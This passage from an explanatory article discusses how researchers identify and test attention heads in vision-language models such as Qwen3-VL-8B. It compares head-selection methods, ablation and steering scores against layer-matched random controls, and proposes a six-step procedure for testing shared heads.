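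Masking the heads found in one model also badly damages another model that has the same language model but a different image encoder. Masking the heads found in Magma-8B reduced LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B's accuracy from 85.8% to 5.8%. Kim and colleagues had suspected that the language model partly determines what each head does, and this result is stronger evidence for that idea.

### Twelve ways to find the heads

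Kadir and Sonntag point out that both claims depended on a single random draw, and that the two studies differed in nearly everything else. They therefore varied how to find the heads and gave every resulting set the same two tests. All their methods rank the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by attention to the correct part of an image:

$$M^h = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\sum_{j \in T} a^h_{ij}\Big]$$

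Here *T* is the set of image tokens in the correct region, and *Q* is the set of tokens whose attention counts. They combined three choices, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 lists of 100 heads:

- **The question:** by position ("What is happening in the third panel from the left?") or by description ("Find the truck.")
- **The tokens in *Q*:** the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the answer
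- **The images:** comic panels or photographs

The gaze heads correspond to questions by position and the last token, and the visual retrieval heads to questions by description and the tokens of the answer or question. To see how much each choice matters, Kadir and Sonntag changed one at a time and counted the heads that stayed on the list:

| Change | Median number of heads shared, out of 100 | Range |
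|---|---|---|
| None, but a different half of the data | not given | 96–99 |
| Different images | 84 | 78–91 |
| Different kind of question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Attention from different tokens | 49 | 36–79 |

The ranking is very stable, but changing the question typically replaces nearly half the heads. Lists for the two kinds of question share only about 36 heads when attention is measured from the last token, but 73 to 79 when it is measured from the question's tokens. A difference between two lists may therefore reflect where the researcher measured attention as much as the model's task.

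### Which heads the model needs

The first of the two tests, the Necessity Contrast Score (NCS), is the masking measure from earlier: the fall in the right answer's probability when the heads can't read the photograph, minus the fall for an unrelated photograph. The other test, the Contrastive Evidence-Region Steering score (CERS), uses a grid of four photographs. The researchers force the heads' attention once onto the photograph that shows the right answer *c* and once onto another one, *d*:

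$$\text{CERS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(c \mid S \to c) - p(c \mid S \to d)\,\big]$$

A score of 1 would mean that the heads fully control whether the model gives answer *c*, and a score of 0 would mean that their direction makes no difference. Each cell in the next table gives the result for heads found on comics, then the result for heads found on photographs.

| Question | Tokens | Necessity (NCS) | Steering (CERS) |
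|---|---|---|---|
| By position | Last token | −0.009 / −0.002 | −0.003 / 0.159 |
| By position | Question | 0.043 / 0.036 | 0.139 / 0.169 |
| By position | Answer | 0.017 / 0.038 | 0.033 / 0.073 |
| By description | Last token | 0.002 / −0.002 | −0.303 / −0.132 |
| By description | Question | 0.116 / 0.126 | 0.173 / 0.148 |
| By description | Answer | 0.030 / 0.010 | 0.078 / 0.102 |

The heads found from the question's tokens are the most necessary, especially for questions by description. Kadir and Sonntag compared each of these two sets with 250 layer-matched random sets. The random sets averaged 0.002 and −0.001, and the selected sets were 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above those averages.

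The large number of draws was needed because twelve lists were tested. More tests make a false positive more likely, so Holm's method, a standard correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by twelve. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which the correction raises to 0.57. With 250 draws, it is 1/251, which the correction raises to 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The other ten lists had only 20 draws, so they couldn't have reached significance however large their effects were.

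Subtracting the result for an unrelated photograph corrected very little. The model gave the right answer a probability of only 0.22 on such photographs, about what guessing would give, so damage to the heads could hardly lower it. This is why the separate tests with sets built to cause general damage matter. Kadir and Sonntag also ran a better-controlled version on a new grid of four photographs. They hid either the photograph with the answer or a different one from the heads, and any general damage should be the same either way. Every set found from the question or the answer produced 25% to 53% of the largest possible difference and beat 100 random sets. The sets found from the last token produced at most 1%.

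The heads affect the answer while the model processes the question. Blocking the image only at the tokens of the question and the answer options had the full effect (0.140 for heads found on photographs), while blocking it only at the last token had none. The model still usually answered correctly without the heads. On photographs that showed the answer, blocking all 100 heads lowered the right answer's probability only from 0.995 to about 0.88.

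The result also holds in other models, but with less certainty. For questions by description and attention from the question's tokens, the score was 0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B, higher than all 20 random sets in each model. In five further tests on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ovis and InternVL families, every set found from the question or answer tokens beat its random set, but each comparison used only one random set. The finding that heads from the last token are unnecessary is less general, because in Qwen3.5-9B these heads scored 0.223, as high as the others.

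### Why steering didn't single out the selected heads

None of the twelve sets steered the model reliably better than random sets from the same layers. The random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, a range that includes the scores of all the selected sets. The most necessary set scored 0.148, and random sets from the same layers averaged 0.147. Comparing selected heads with only one random set could have shown a large advantage, no advantage or a large disadvantage, depending on which random set was used.

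This doesn't overturn the 83.1% for gaze heads, because a forced choice between four photographs is a different task from describing a comic strip. The result may also depend on the steering strength. To steer a head, Kadir and Sonntag add a number β to its attention scores for the chosen photograph and subtract β from those for the other three. They used β = 10,000, the default in the code for gaze heads. After the softmax, the chosen photograph gets almost all of the head's attention, which leaves almost none for the text or the other photographs.

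At β = 3, how much attention a head gives the chosen photograph still depends on how much it gave before. Adding 3 to an attention score multiplies its weight by about 20 before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. On average, heads in the most necessary set gave 16.5% of their attention to the image, and heads in its random sets gave 5.6%. If this attention was spread evenly over the four photographs, an average head from the most necessary set would now give the chosen photograph about half of its attention, and an average random head would give it less than a quarter.

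In a small pilot at β = 3, the two most necessary sets scored 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. Each beat all five of its random sets, but with only five, the p-value can't be below 1/6. Their advantage could also arise because weak steering has more effect on heads that already attend to the image. Testing this requires random heads matched to the selected ones by attention to the image as well as by layer.

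Kadir and Sonntag used controls of this kind for their main results at full strength. They sorted heads into five groups by attention to the image and drew each replacement from the same layer and group where possible. The necessity results held under these controls. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), which studies how models compare two images, also tests its selected heads against random heads from the same layers and against heads with similar attention. In three of four comparisons, the heads with similar attention did about as well as random ones. In the fourth, they closed about 40% of the gap between the selected and random heads, so attention alone can account for part of an apparent advantage.

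### Heads found by attention and heads found by ablation

None of this directly confirms or refutes the lists in V-SEAM because, as Kim and colleagues found, a head's attention to the image poorly predicts its effect on the answer. Ablating a head that doesn't attend to the image can still have a large effect if the head carries "dog" from the question to the last token. The 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend most to the image had a necessity score of −0.002, no better than random.

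Ranking heads by attention also can't separate heads that help a prediction from heads that hurt it, so Kadir and Sonntag's results don't show whether any head makes the right answer less likely.

The number of heads differs too. Wang and colleagues list ten heads for each kind of question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the necessity effect was small (0.015 to 0.045) for sets of 20 to 60 heads and grew to between 0.09 and 0.20 for sets of 100 to 160. When Kadir and Sonntag drew random subsets of 9 to 29 heads from sets that were clearly necessary as a whole, the subsets had no detectable effect. Ten heads can therefore appear unimportant even if they belong to a larger set that is necessary.

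### A procedure for testing shared heads

The same controls can test whether objects, attributes and relationships share heads. A sound test would have six steps:

1. **Use one format for every category.** Word every question as "Is there...?", including those about colour and position, and ask all three kinds about the same photographs, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Measure the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer. Then repeat the test with questions that offer two named options, to find heads that only serve the yes/no format.
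2. **Split the photographs into three parts.** Use two parts to make separate lists of heads, and keep the third for testing. All questions about one photograph should stay in the same part, or the test questions won't be entirely new.
3. **Measure how well each list agrees with itself.** Rank the heads separately on the first two parts, replacing each head's output with its mean over all categories. The agreement between the two rankings sets a ceiling for the overlap between categories.
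4. **Draw many layer-matched random sets.** Exclude the selected heads, and add controls matched on attention to the image if the claim is about what the heads see.
5. **Remove each category's heads and test all three categories.** Use the third part of the photographs, and compare every result with the random sets.
6. **Repeat with different numbers of heads.** Lists of 10, 20, 50 and 100 can lead to different conclusions.

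For the third step, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the lists for category *a* from the two parts, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ those for category *b*. Kadir and Sonntag divide the overlap between two settings by the geometric mean of their ceilings, which here gives

$$r(a,b) = \frac{O(a_1, b_2)}{\sqrt{O(a_1,a_2)\; O(b_1,b_2)}}$$

If the two lists for colour share six heads, the two for material share six, and a colour list shares three with a material list, then *r* = 3/6 = 0.5. The colour and material lists share half as many heads as two lists for the same property do, although the raw overlap is only three in ten. If two lists for the same property shared only three heads, the same overlap of three between colour and material would give *r* = 1.

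The fifth step matters because lists can differ while the categories still depend on each other's heads. These invented results show the fall in the logit difference after removing supporting heads, with the average for random sets already subtracted:

| Heads removed | Objects | Attributes | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| For objects | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| For attributes | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| For relationships | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

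Here the heads for attributes and relationships are specific to their categories, but those for objects serve all three, perhaps because the model has to find an object before it can judge its colour or position. Counting the overlapping heads might not reveal this at all. If Wang and colleagues' claim is right, removing any category's list of opposing heads should improve all three categories by similar amounts.

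Testing three lists on three categories, for both supporting and opposing heads, gives 18 comparisons. To pass Holm's correction, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.05/18, which requires at least 359 random draws for each comparison. With 500 test questions per category, the random sets would need about 3.2 million runs, a quarter of the number needed to ablate every head in LLaVA-1.5-7B on all of Wang and colleagues' questions.
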